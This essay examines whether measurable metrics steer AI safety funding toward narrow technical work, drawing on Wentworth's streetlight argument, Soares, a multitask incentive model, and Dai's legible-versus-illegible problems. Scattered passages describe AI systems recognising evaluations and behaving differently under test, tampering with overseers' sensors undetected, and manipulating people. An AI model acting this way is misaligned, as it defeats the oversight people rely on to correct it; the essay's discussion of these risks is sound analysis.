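# Measurable metrics and the direction of AI safety work

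## What counts as measurable safety work

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction, or a capable system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Some people in the field train and test models, and some develop mathematical theories of idealised agents. Others draft legislation, advise governments, or study how officials make decisions about a technology that few of them understand. All of these activities draw on a limited pool of money and trained people, so someone has to decide which work to fund.

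Decisions about the direction of AI safety work often rely on metrics, the numbers people use to judge work. Critics complain that relying on them pulls effort toward narrow technical projects and away from work that nobody knows how to score. Defenders reply that researchers are more likely to be able to solve a problem if they can measure progress on it. The meaning of "measurable" isn't plain, though both sides use the word as if it were.

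### Evaluations, benchmarks and paper counts

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates new models to find out, for instance, how much they would help someone planning a cyberattack. Some evaluations are open-ended, such as red teaming, in which testers try anything they can think of to make a model misbehave.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare one system with another. For example, a benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) contains harmful requests disguised in various ways, and the score is the share that the model refuses.

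AI companies use both kinds of test to decide whether a model is ready for release and what safeguards it needs. Governments rely on them too. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes current AI oversight as largely measurement before release. The article's explanation is that regulators want definite thresholds, policymakers want indicators they can interpret, and organisations buying AI tools want ratings they can compare.

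Paper counts apply to people and programmes, not to models. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, advertised 446 past fellows, more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, which means that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. The advertisement suggests that MATS expects these figures to impress applicants, but it doesn't show that anyone got a place or a grant because of a count.

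An unsigned review of selection at MATS comes closer to actual decisions. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. After a first screen, a language model graded the remaining applications against rubrics. In the empirical research track, a formula combined the grades: 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. Roughly the top 600 applicants went on to individual mentors, and about 120 people received offers. The review also has a table of outcomes for earlier fellows, with columns for publications, papers at top conferences, later funding and type of employer. Of the 20 respondents from one 2024–25-era cohort, 75% reported a publication and 30% a paper at a top conference. The survey was opt-in and, according to the review, probably over-represents successful alumni. The table has no column for whether anyone's research made AI safer, which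 a survey probably couldn't measure.

Other programmes present themselves differently. *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), from the AI governance organisation GovAI, introduces a cohort by what its fellows worked on. The contrast is weak, since a wrap-up post and a recruiting notice serve different purposes.

Theoretical computer scientists, in a neighbouring field, have written frankly about how hiring committees judge candidates. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, repeats a saying about university administrators, "Deans can't read but they can count," and adds that computer scientists too often count papers as well. Fortnow blames a metric-driven culture for a rise in papers that are just good enough for a conference to accept, and expects AI to make the problem worse. One group of theory faculty has proposed that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from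 July 2026 onward. But the blogger siddevic, in *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, doubts the popular view that the number of ordinary papers no longer tracks a candidate's quality at all.

### What "measurable" can mean

Calling a project measurable may mean that its output can be counted, for example in papers or benchmark points. It may also mean that an analyst could estimate the project's effect on risk, or that its value is legible, meaning easy for a particular audience to see, understand and check. An output measure captures what a project produced, an outcome measure estimates how much it reduced risk, and a project can do well on one without having the other.

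Suppose a technical team trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and its benchmark score rises from 70% to 95%. The improvement is easy to count and easy for the company's leaders to understand. But the effect on risk depends on how well the model resists the attacks people will try that aren't in the benchmark, how much harm attackers could have done without the model, and whether the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Volkswagen's cars, for example, behaved differently in emissions tests because its engineers wrote software that detected a test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. Regulators had a precise number they understood, but it didn't reflect emissions on the road. An AI model could behave differently under test without any engineer planning it, because the most advanced models can sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, as Issues in Science and Technology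 reports.

Suppose a few lawyers spend two years getting a duty to report serious incidents into a law, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems. Counting their output gives one clause, which is useless as a measure. A regulator may see the clause's value immediately, while a funder with a background in machine learning may find nothing to check. Yet its effect on risk could be easier to estimate than the jailbreak project's, because once reports come in, an analyst can check whether a failure at one company recurs at others after the first report. The estimate would be rough, though. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring AI systems after release are still at an early stage.

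Something can also become more legible without changing. In the MATS alumni survey, 32 respondents credited the fellowship with improving their research or technical skill, and 30 with strengthening their résumé. A better résumé lets an employer see more of what a person can do, even if the person's abilities haven't improved.

The incident-reporting clause is an example of institutional work, which builds or reforms the laws, agencies, agreements and company rules that govern AI. People often discuss institutional work together with epistemic work, which aims to improve how people and organisations form beliefs and make decisions about AI. The actual work is a poor fit for the view, common in much of the debate, that technical research is measurable and these other two kinds of work are not.

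*Embedded Agency* (2019) is a technical paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about. It belongs to conceptual alignment theory, which tries to work out what it would mean for an AI system to have the goals its makers intend. Its results are distinctions and open problems. Better distinctions don't raise a score on any benchmark, so readers have to understand the work to judge whether it is good.

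Forecasting is epistemic work that is unusually easy to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Contests can rank forecasters, human or machine, by averaging their scores over many questions. The Brier score doesn't measure whether a better forecast leads a government to a better decision.

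### Targeted work, broad work and the choice of problems

Separately, safety work can be targeted, addressing one specified hazard, or broad, improving society's general ability to handle many. The terms come from the philosopher Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), and his talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013). The talk contrasts work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to deal with whatever comes.

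EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's reference wiki, makes the idea more precise by separating the number of steps between an action and its effect from the number of paths. Handing out bed nets saves lives in a few steps along one path: someone distributes the net, a family hangs it, and mosquitoes don't bite. Promoting peace might lower the risk of catastrophe along countless long paths. An evaluator can check every step of the bed-net programme but can't trace all the paths from peace to lower risk, which is the main reason broad work tends to lack outcome measures.

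Advocates of broad work, such as education and science, defend it by appealing to history. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future people to have them. That person could have helped by teaching or by defending science against its enemies, but not by sketching telephones. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that the comparison is misleading because most of today's existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) comes from technologies that people have developed since the mid-twentieth century, so targeted work can now address known threats. Ord adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. But that comparison includes all broad work, so it gives little evidence about whether institutional work on AI has enough funding.

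Ord's point about funding is an appeal to neglectedness, one part of a framework that many philanthropists use to choose among problems. By the account in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that gives career advice, the framework originated with Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work. It asks how much good solving the whole problem would do (importance), how much progress added effort would buy (tractability) and how few resources the problem already receives (neglectedness). In the quantitative version these are factors in a product:

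good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the quantity a funder wants. The scores are logarithmic, so the funder can add them, and a difference of two points represents a factor of ten. For example, a problem scores 4 for tractability if doubling the direct effort would solve 1% of what remains, and 6 if it would solve 10%.

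Metrics enter the framework mostly through tractability. 80,000 Hours says this is usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires a forecast, while the others mostly require looking at what exists. One of its rules of thumb is to ask whether rigorous evidence already supports some cost-effective way of making progress, which is easier to answer for a problem with good measures. But another is to ask whether some approach might make a huge contribution even though it probably won't work, so the framework doesn't require funders to prefer what is already measurable. Carefully chosen narrow problems also tend to outscore broad ones, as "combating malaria" outscores "global health". A funder who compares "jailbreak resistance" with "AI governance" has therefore partly decided the result by defining one problem more narrowly than the other.

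### Goodhart's law and the streetlight

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes how Keith Hoskin restated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The usual example is a school that teaches to the test.

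Several different things can go wrong under that one name. *Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the measure is only loosely related to the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: hard optimisation pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: the measure and the goal move together without the measure producing the goal, so that raising one does nothing for the other.
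- Adversarial: somebody with other aims games the measure, as Volkswagen did.

The popular version of Goodhart's law is also too strong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the gap between the measure and the true goal as a random quantity, and prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often very large gaps occur (the tail of the distribution). Roughly, the highest scorers are still mostly the best if huge errors are rare. If huge errors are common enough, the highest scorers are mostly the luckiest or the most misleading, and pushing the score further becomes useless (the weak form of the law) or actively harmful (the strong form). Nobody knows what that tail looks like for a safety benchmark. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to check a metric, but citing it does not show that the metric has failed.

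The streetlight effect is a separate worry that would remain even if every score were accurate. The name comes from a joke that dates back to at least 1924 (O'Toole, 2013, *Joke*), in which a drunk man looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he lost them in the park, because that is where the light is. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth applies the joke to AI safety and argues that most researchers in the field work where progress is easy to show. But the drunk knows where he lost his keys, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about where to look. For a researcher who has no idea, starting where progress is easy to show may be reasonable.

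### What the critics would have to show

People usually present the complaint about metrics as a single claim, but it contains three, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One claim is that metrics move money and people to different work than they would have gone to otherwise. A breakdown of spending can't establish this on its own. A field might be mostly technical because funders like scores, because engineers founded it, or because its members sincerely believe that the danger lies in the technology. Better evidence would come from comparing decisions made with and without a metric, or from following a funder that changed its method. MATS used applicant scores to sort people within an empirical research track. The scores plainly affected who reached the mentors, but they don't show whether metrics move anyone from institutional work to technical work.

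Another claim is that the shift does harm. To support it, a critic has to argue that the neglected work would have reduced risk more than the favored work, which requires outcome measures or at least a careful estimate. But if the effects of institutional work are as hard to estimate as critics say, so is the loss from neglecting it. Defenders of the present allocation have a similar problem, because a rising benchmark score measures output and can't show that the money was well spent.

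The remaining claim is that some other way of allocating resources would do better, which has to be judged by comparison with real alternatives, flaws included. Fortnow dislikes counting papers but doesn't like the substitutes much better. Recommendation letters in computer science are as positive as their writers can make them without lying, and many now seem to be AI-generated. As a department chair, Fortnow asked each candidate to submit a single paper for the committee to read, and is not sure that anyone always read it. STOC, a leading theory conference, now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch, describes the video as a welcome check on whether authors understand their own papers, but raises the concern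 that reviewers who judge by it will mark down people whose first language isn't English.

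## The argument that easily scored work crowds out important work

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post, alignment theorist John Wentworth proposed several ways metrics could move people to different work. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems and refers doubtful readers to other essays for the argument. The post is an attempt to explain how a field full of sincere people could end up working on those problems.

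### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and have a short grant or a place in a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob spends his on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. By the end, Alice understands far better why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical AI governance. Bob has some small, tangible results. He feels he is making progress, his funders can see the results, and he carries on.

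Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing for any problem that humanity's survival is likely to depend on. A funder can easily see Bob's results but would have trouble telling that they don't help with such a problem. Alice might well have fared worse if she had persisted. One commenter on the post described several unfunded attempts at the hard version of the problem, each lasting months and ending in burnout.

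Funders' renewal decisions can change a field a lot without anyone changing their mind. In an invented example, 100 newcomers split evenly between measurable work and other work, and at each round funders renew 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. After two rounds, 32 people remain in the first group and 8 in the second.

| Round | Measurable work | Other work | Measurable share |
|---|---|---|---|
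| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| 3 | 26 | 3 | 89% |

After three rounds, nearly nine in ten of the people left do measurable work, though none of them has switched from what they started with. This result depends heavily on the gap between the renewal rates. If funders renewed 70% of the second group, about 17 of them would remain and measurable work would make up 60% of the field. The result also depends on recruitment. If 100 more people arrived every round and split evenly between the two groups, the field would settle at about 75% measurable work, but if newcomers copied the people already there, it would drift toward 100%.

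This arithmetic holds even if the second group's work is no better. Funders might renew fewer of those projects because more of them are hopeless, and Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. But the arithmetic does mean that a research topic's popularity is poor evidence of its importance, because an easily scored topic would become popular whether or not it was important.

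Wentworth thinks newcomers often turn away from hard problems before any funder has judged them, so selection doesn't explain everything. Carol, also imaginary, is studying latent knowledge when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. In extreme cases the overseers would never find out, so they couldn't correct the system or train it to do better. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, but within seconds, seeing no way to begin, she goes back to something easier and finds a reason afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem manageable, or decide that she is only trying to help with near-term AI, which will then solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she just doesn't ask whether the easier work helps, because the people around her treat it as useful.

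Wentworth admits that this is speculation about other people's thoughts. It is hard to refute, because any reason Carol gives for her choice can count as a rationalisation. One commenter doubted that it happens at all, arguing that the field rewards people who discover new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier researchers had said openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to earn a living.

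Wentworth suggests that a different kind of selection operates at AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI needs a safety strategy and consults two respected thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other holds a view that can be read, with some stretching, as permitting racing. The company adopts the second view, and the version that spreads among its staff is friendlier to racing than the original. This example doesn't involve scores, so it supports a worry about incentives in general more than the complaint about metrics. It is also hypothetical, but Thomas Kwa agrees that people at AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. His review of the post is critical and defends much so-called streetlighting as a sensible focus on tractable problems.

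Short grants are a more ordinary cause, and people on both sides recognise it. A project that needs two years to produce anything has no results to show at a six-month review, however good it is. When a physics PhD student asked in the comments how to contribute, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another alignment theorist, warned that the MATS fellowship would push a newcomer toward streetlit research, and that the pressure would continue afterwards as they applied for an extension, wrote a grant proposal and considered jobs. Benson-Tilsen would rather see a promising person get $30,000 a year to think about the problem from scratch. Another researcher had stopped chasing papers and would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. Even a defender of MATS, who thought its mentoring and peer criticism very valuable, agreed that fellows ideally wouldn't have to compete for grants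 so early, and wanted some of them to have one or two years free of six-month deadlines.

### The problem Soares expects nobody to attack

How much this matters depends on whether work like Bob's is irrelevant. Wentworth refers doubters to essays including *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its work on the theory of alignment. Soares expects that AI systems' abilities will at some point suddenly carry over to many kinds of new situations, but that the good behaviour they learned in training will not. Soares calls this the sharp left turn and asks whether each research plan would still work afterwards.

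One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that this assumes a solution to the hard part, which is keeping a very capable system aimed at a chosen goal. He says nobody knows how to do this even for a goal as simple as making diamonds, and truth is a much more complicated concept than diamond.

Another plan, for Alice's problem, is to train a second system alongside the first to report what the first knows, including any thoughts of deception. Soares compares this to scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. They decode the visual cortex and feel they are doing well, until one species starts reasoning about abstract mathematics and their tools can't follow it. Likewise, the second system might lose track of the first just as the first became dangerous. If it did keep up, it would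 itself be very capable, and someone would have to make sure it was reporting honestly.

Soares approves of projects that would solve the central problem if they succeeded, even when success looks unlikely. A hundred such projects, fairly independent of each other and with two hundred people working on them, would be grounds for some optimism. But Soares thinks the large majority of the field, counted by hours of work, isn't trying to solve the problem, and predicts "death by problem not assailed."

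Soares wrote the objections as dialogues with imagined versions of the researchers and didn't check most of them with the people concerned. A bigger weakness is that his argument depends on the sharp left turn, and he expects little more evidence about it before it happens. Good results on today's models therefore can't count for much against the argument. He may be right that such evidence will be scarce, but a funder who doubts the premise has no way to test it.

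Soares strongly endorses interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, which is experimental and produces plenty of countable results, so the objection is not to measurable research itself. Soares's complaint about interpretability is that researchers have chosen goals they can reach, and could keep reaching them without ever learning enough to reshape a dangerous system.

### Paying for one task out of two

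Wentworth's selection argument is about who stays in a field. An economic model of how one person divides their effort leads to a similar worry. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a flat salary because they expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

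The same model can describe a funder and a safety researcher. Task 1 is improving benchmark results, and task 2 is working on a problem that yields nothing to count. The funder can measure only task 1, and measures it with some error. The symbols are:

- t1 and t2: the researcher's effort on each task, counted from the level the researcher would choose unpaid. A negative t2 means less work on task 2 than the researcher would have done on a flat salary.
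- B1 and B2: the value to the funder of one more unit of effort on each task.
- C1 and C2: the cost to the researcher of one more unit of effort on each task. Both are zero at the unpaid level.
- C11 and C22: how fast C1 rises with t1, and how fast C2 rises with t2.
- C12: how much a unit of effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for the same attention.
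- a1: the bonus for each unit of measured output.
- s1²: the variance of the measurement error, meaning how noisy the score is.
- r: how much the researcher dislikes risk.

Because the score is noisy, a bonus makes the researcher's income uncertain. Under the assumptions that Holmstrom and Milgrom make about attitudes to risk, this uncertainty is as bad for the researcher as losing ½·r·s1²·a1² in pay. The salary and bonus only move money from one party to the other, so the best contract for the two together maximises

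B − C − ½·r·s1²·a1²

where B is the total value of the work and C is its total cost to the researcher.

The researcher adds effort to each task until the cost of one more unit equals the pay for it. Task 2 earns no bonus, so

C1 = a1 and C2 = 0

If the funder raises the bonus slightly, t1 rises. That makes task 2 harder, so the researcher cuts t2 by C12/C22 for each unit added to t1, which brings C2 back to zero. The cut makes task 1 a little easier, so C1 rises by only D = C11 − C12²/C22 for each unit of t1, and t1 rises by 1/D for each unit of bonus.

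At the best bonus, a further small increase brings no net gain. The increase adds 1/D units of task 1, each worth B1 to the funder and costing the researcher a1. It removes C12/(C22·D) units of task 2, each worth B2, and saves the researcher nothing at the margin because C2 is zero. It also adds r·s1²·a1 to the cost of risk. Therefore

(B1 − a1)/D − B2·C12/(C22·D) − r·s1²·a1 = 0

Multiplying by D and solving for the bonus gives

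a1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s1²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

In the formula for the bonus, the numerator is the value of the measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus when the score is noisy or the researcher dislikes risk.

For example, let C11 = C22 = 1, C12 = 0.5, r·s1² = 1 and B1 = 1, so that each extra unit of benchmark work displaces half a unit of the other work. If the two tasks are equally valuable (B2 = 1), the best bonus is 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29. It would be 0.5 if the tasks didn't compete. If the unmeasured task is three times as valuable (B2 = 3), the best bonus is −0.5/1.75, or about −0.29, so in principle the funder should charge the researcher for benchmark results. In practice the researcher could avoid the charge by withholding results, so the sensible bonus is zero.

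If the funder ignores task 2 and sets the bonus as though B2 were zero, at about 0.57, the researcher does 0.76 units more benchmark work and 0.38 units less of task 2. If B2 is really 3, the funder gains 0.76 in value and loses 1.14, even though the only number the funder sees has gone up.

A more accurate benchmark wouldn't solve this, because the measurement error appears only in the denominator. Reducing it can change the size of the best bonus but not its sign. With a perfectly accurate score and B2 = 3, the best bonus would be −0.5. A funder would have to find a way to measure task 2 or make the tasks compete less.

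Running experiments might also make it easier for a researcher to think about the hard problem. In that case C12 is negative, and rewarding experiments produces more of both kinds of work. With C12 = −0.5 and B2 = 1, the best bonus rises to about 0.86. People who defend experiments on current models as a way to build skills and tools for harder problems are in effect assuming that C12 is negative. Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen are assuming the opposite, and neither side has measured it.

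The model describes some features of safety research well. Researchers have limited attention, and many do work that nobody rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers will do some work without being rewarded for it, since otherwise teachers on a flat salary would do nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits safety research less well in other respects. Funders seldom tie pay to benchmark scores. They either renew a grant or don't, which puts most of the pressure on researchers who are close to the cutoff. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, which is about right for a short grant but much too short for a hard problem. Safety researchers also have several possible funders and employers, so if one funder stops rewarding benchmark results, an AI company or a university may still reward them.

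The least realistic assumption is that the funder knows B1 and B2. With the numbers above, the best bonus reaches zero when B2 is 2. Wentworth and Soares would presumably put B2 far higher, and a researcher who thinks experiments on current models are the main route to safety would put it lower. Each of them could use the formula to decide what to pay for, but not to determine whose estimate is right.

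To remedy this, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one person has the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another has the rest. In safety research, a funder could pay a benchmark team by results and a theorist by salary. That would keep the theorist's attention on theory but wouldn't protect their job. At the next budget, the benchmark team will have results to show and the theorist may not, so the selection Wentworth describes would begin again.

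### Extending the argument to institutions

Wentworth's post is mainly about research on hard theoretical problems losing out to easier research, usually experiments on current models. People who want more institutional or epistemic work can use the same argument, but they have to adapt it. In Wentworth's example, Alice leaves theory for technical governance, so the selection favors governance. Soares also has little hope for politics. Soares judged that the chance for AI companies to agree not to race had passed by late 2015, and doubts that officials could tell a real technical solution from a bad one, but endorses people who want to try.

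The main difference is that work can be hard to score without being hard to start. Carol turned away because she had no idea what to do next. Someone trying to get an incident-reporting duty into law usually knows to meet the legislator's staff, draft a clause, answer objections, and come back next month. But they have no proof that last month's meeting achieved anything. Wentworth's proposed fix for the field, recruiting people as technically able as physics postdocs, wouldn't help with that, but longer funding might.

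*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post about the closure of a US advocacy group, explains why policy advocacy is slow. Congressional staff have very little time for any one subject. Large companies can buy influence by hiring former staffers as lobbyists, while a small advocacy group has to earn it through persistence and credibility, which are hard to show in a progress report.

Suppose a patient advocacy project has a 10% chance each year of contributing to an important law. There is a 73% chance that it will have nothing to show after three years. A worthless project would have nothing to show either, so three years without results are only weak evidence that a project is worthless. A funder who insists on yearly results will usually cut both projects, and a funder who doesn't will sometimes support the worthless one for a long time. Bob's funders face the same problem, but they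 don't see it because he has small results to show.

Credit is also harder to assign, because a law usually has many people behind it who can all claim a share. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that when a firm's employees divide their time between individual projects and a joint effort in which nobody can tell who did what, rewarding the individual projects draws them away from the joint effort. Similarly, a policy institute that promotes people for their own reports could lose their help with a coalition's shared campaign.

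The multitask model applies only when one person or organisation does both kinds of work, as when a policy institute has to choose between writing another report and holding another round of meetings. A machine-learning engineer and a lobbyist don't share working hours, so paying the engineer a bonus doesn't make lobbying any harder. Their work competes for a funder's budget, and the selection model describes that competition better.

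*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* finds the same bias inside AI governance. The post argues that the field gives more status to research than to advocacy, and says it has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States. Funders also see repetition as redundant, although people usually need to hear an argument many times before it convinces them. Funders therefore count a second report on a policy as new output but see a fifth conversation about the first report as waste. Moving money from technical research to governance might then pay for more papers rather than for the neglected advocacy.

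The post argues that officials have hardly heard the case, citing as evidence that fewer than 1% of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue explicitly mentioned existential risks. This is suggestive, though a submission could discuss the danger in other words. The post proposes judging governance work by how many minds it changes. That is closer to an outcome than a count of papers, but it would be another metric, and it would reward advocates for targeting people who were about to agree anyway.

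Much the same could happen in epistemic work. An organisation might run forecasting tournaments and also help ministries use forecasts. Only the tournaments produce scores, so if the organisation is under pressure to show results, it has good reason to run more of them.

It's less clear that metrics cause this. Some critics of AI governance funding complain that the major funders use no formal scoring criteria and hire mostly people with research backgrounds, who find research proposals easier to appreciate. If the critics are right, the bias comes from what a particular group of people finds easy to understand, and a funder could have it without using metrics. Written criteria might even reduce the bias if they included advocacy.

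### Replies from Gao and Kidd

The machine-learning researcher Leo Gao, commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment*, agreed that much of the work on aligning systems like today's is streetlighting, but disagreed that the whole field had gone wrong. Gao compared it with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. For years some specialists in language and vision dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers with no grasp of meaning. They were partly right, but neural networks still turned out to be a big step forward. Gao argued that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like work on its central difficulty. Gao estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, are useless for building general AI, and yet the field has moved alarmingly fast.

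Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but thought the problem in alignment is that the bad work is also the work that spreads. Wentworth also accepted that progress can be indirect, but proposed testing whether a result will still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and changed many things along the way that nobody can yet predict. Wentworth thinks most research on current systems clearly fails this test.

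Gao replied that the same had been true of capabilities research. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws that developers later used to guide their work on much larger models. GPT-2 could write stories about unicorns, but at the time nobody could be sure whether it was a first step toward general AI or an amusement.

This history is good evidence that a field can reward the wrong work and still succeed. But capabilities researchers had the advantage that larger models visibly did more, which eventually settled the argument whatever the reviewers had thought. Alignment researchers will have a similar advantage if methods that would fail in very capable systems also fail, in milder ways, in weaker ones. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, they may not find out that their methods fail until it's too late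 to change course. So Gao's comparison is only as strong as the case for expecting those milder failures to come first.

Wentworth and Gao agreed about interpretability when they discussed particular projects. Wentworth thought it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Gao also saw promise in other areas, including building and studying small models that misbehave, and finding out why neural networks generalise as they do. Wentworth considered nearly all of this useless for aligning systems much smarter than people, except perhaps as propaganda. They saw the same incentives but disagreed about the value of the research, which the selection model can't determine.

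Wentworth blamed the field's recruitment, saying that effective altruism student clubs brought in mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who weren't skilled enough to make progress on the hard problems. Ryan Kidd of MATS corrected him, saying that undergraduates made up only about 20% of fellows in roughly the last four MATS programmes, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. In the most recent application round, the largest source of applicants was personal recommendation, followed by posts on X and an AI safety course, with student groups sixth.

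For MATS, at least, these figures refute Wentworth's account of who is joining the field. They don't refute the selection model, which applies to people of any age or ability as long as funders can see some kinds of progress more easily than others. To test that model, someone would have to follow newcomers who began on different kinds of problems and record whose funding continued. MATS could begin by sorting its alumni funding data by the problem each person started with.

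## The argument that solving visible problems can raise risk

In Wentworth's story, Bob's research does nothing for humanity's survival, so funding it wastes money. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, goes further in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), arguing that some successful safety research leaves humanity in more danger than if nobody had done it.

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy one, while it looks unsolved. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that they may well deploy anyway. Dai accepts that this is really a spectrum. With "visible" and "hidden" for Dai's two terms, the argument has three premises:

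1. Leaders hold back deployment while visible problems remain open.
2. Solving a visible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves researchers less time to solve hidden problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk, much like capabilities research. The best approach to a hidden problem is to make it visible. Dai considers this almost as good as solving the problem, because leaders will then wait for a solution. Trying to solve a hidden problem directly is less promising, since a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem its leaders don't understand.

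Dai gives examples in a follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). Human morality may often come from status games that amplify random parts of what people value, with frightening results if powerful AI systems act on it. AI could also manipulate people without anyone intending it, and the power it gives people could corrupt them. A model could pass every current safety test while all of these problems remained unsolved. Dai doubts that anyone can explain the whole list to the people who matter, and suggests persuading leaders that there are probably serious problems they can't see. This epistemic work would have no obvious metric.

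Dai's argument depends on what leaders can see, which is often a benchmark score. An executive who sees a low score for jailbreak resistance knows that the problem is open, but may think it is solved if the score is high. The argument therefore favours some kinds of measurable work over others. Publishing a test that most models fail makes a problem more visible, and one commenter on Dai's post pointed out that a run of failed defences against jailbreaks could strengthen the case for caution. Raising the score, however, brings deployment forward. If the score rises while the problem remains, whether by accident or through safetywashing, leaders stop waiting without any gain in safety.

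### A model with invented numbers

How much harm solving visible problems does depends on how likely leaders are to wait. Suppose researchers solve a hidden problem at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the chance it is still unsolved after t years is e^(−0.2t). Suppose also that deploying AI with the problem unsolved always ends in catastrophe. The risk is then 37% if AI is deployed after 5 years and 45% if it is deployed after 4. All the numbers in the model are invented.

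Now a team solves a visible problem. If leaders would have waited for the solution, they deploy in year 4 instead of year 5, and the risk rises by about 8.1 percentage points. There is no offsetting benefit, because these leaders wouldn't have deployed without a solution. If leaders would not have waited, the date stays the same and the solution cuts the risk by, say, 5 points. Let h be the probability that leaders wait. The expected change in risk, in percentage points, is

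8.1h − 5(1 − h)

The work does net harm when this is positive, which happens when h is above about 0.38. Other assumptions move the threshold a long way:

| Assumption changed | Work does net harm if h is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| Solving the visible problem cuts risk by 1 point | 0.11 |
| The hidden problem causes catastrophe only half the time | 0.55 |
| Deployment moves forward by six weeks, not a year | 0.85 |

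The third row matters for Dai's philosophical examples. A commenter thought most of them could be left until after people had built a very capable AI system, provided people could still correct it. If so, deploying before anyone has solved them is less dangerous than it is in the model. The last row is a little unfair to Dai, because a project that saves only six weeks probably also cuts risk by less than 5 points.

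The value of making a hidden problem visible also depends on h. Just before deployment in year 5, solving the problem would remove all 37 points of risk. Making it visible would remove only 37h points, because leaders who don't wait will deploy anyway. That is 33 points if h is 0.9, which is almost as good as solving the problem, but only 14 if h is 0.38. Visibility might also attract researchers and funders, which the model leaves out. Still, someone who doubts that leaders wait has reason to doubt both of Dai's conclusions.

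### Whether leaders wait

Many commenters doubted it. One noted that alignment problems were already plainly unsolved and that nobody powerful was moving to halt development. About a week after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI.

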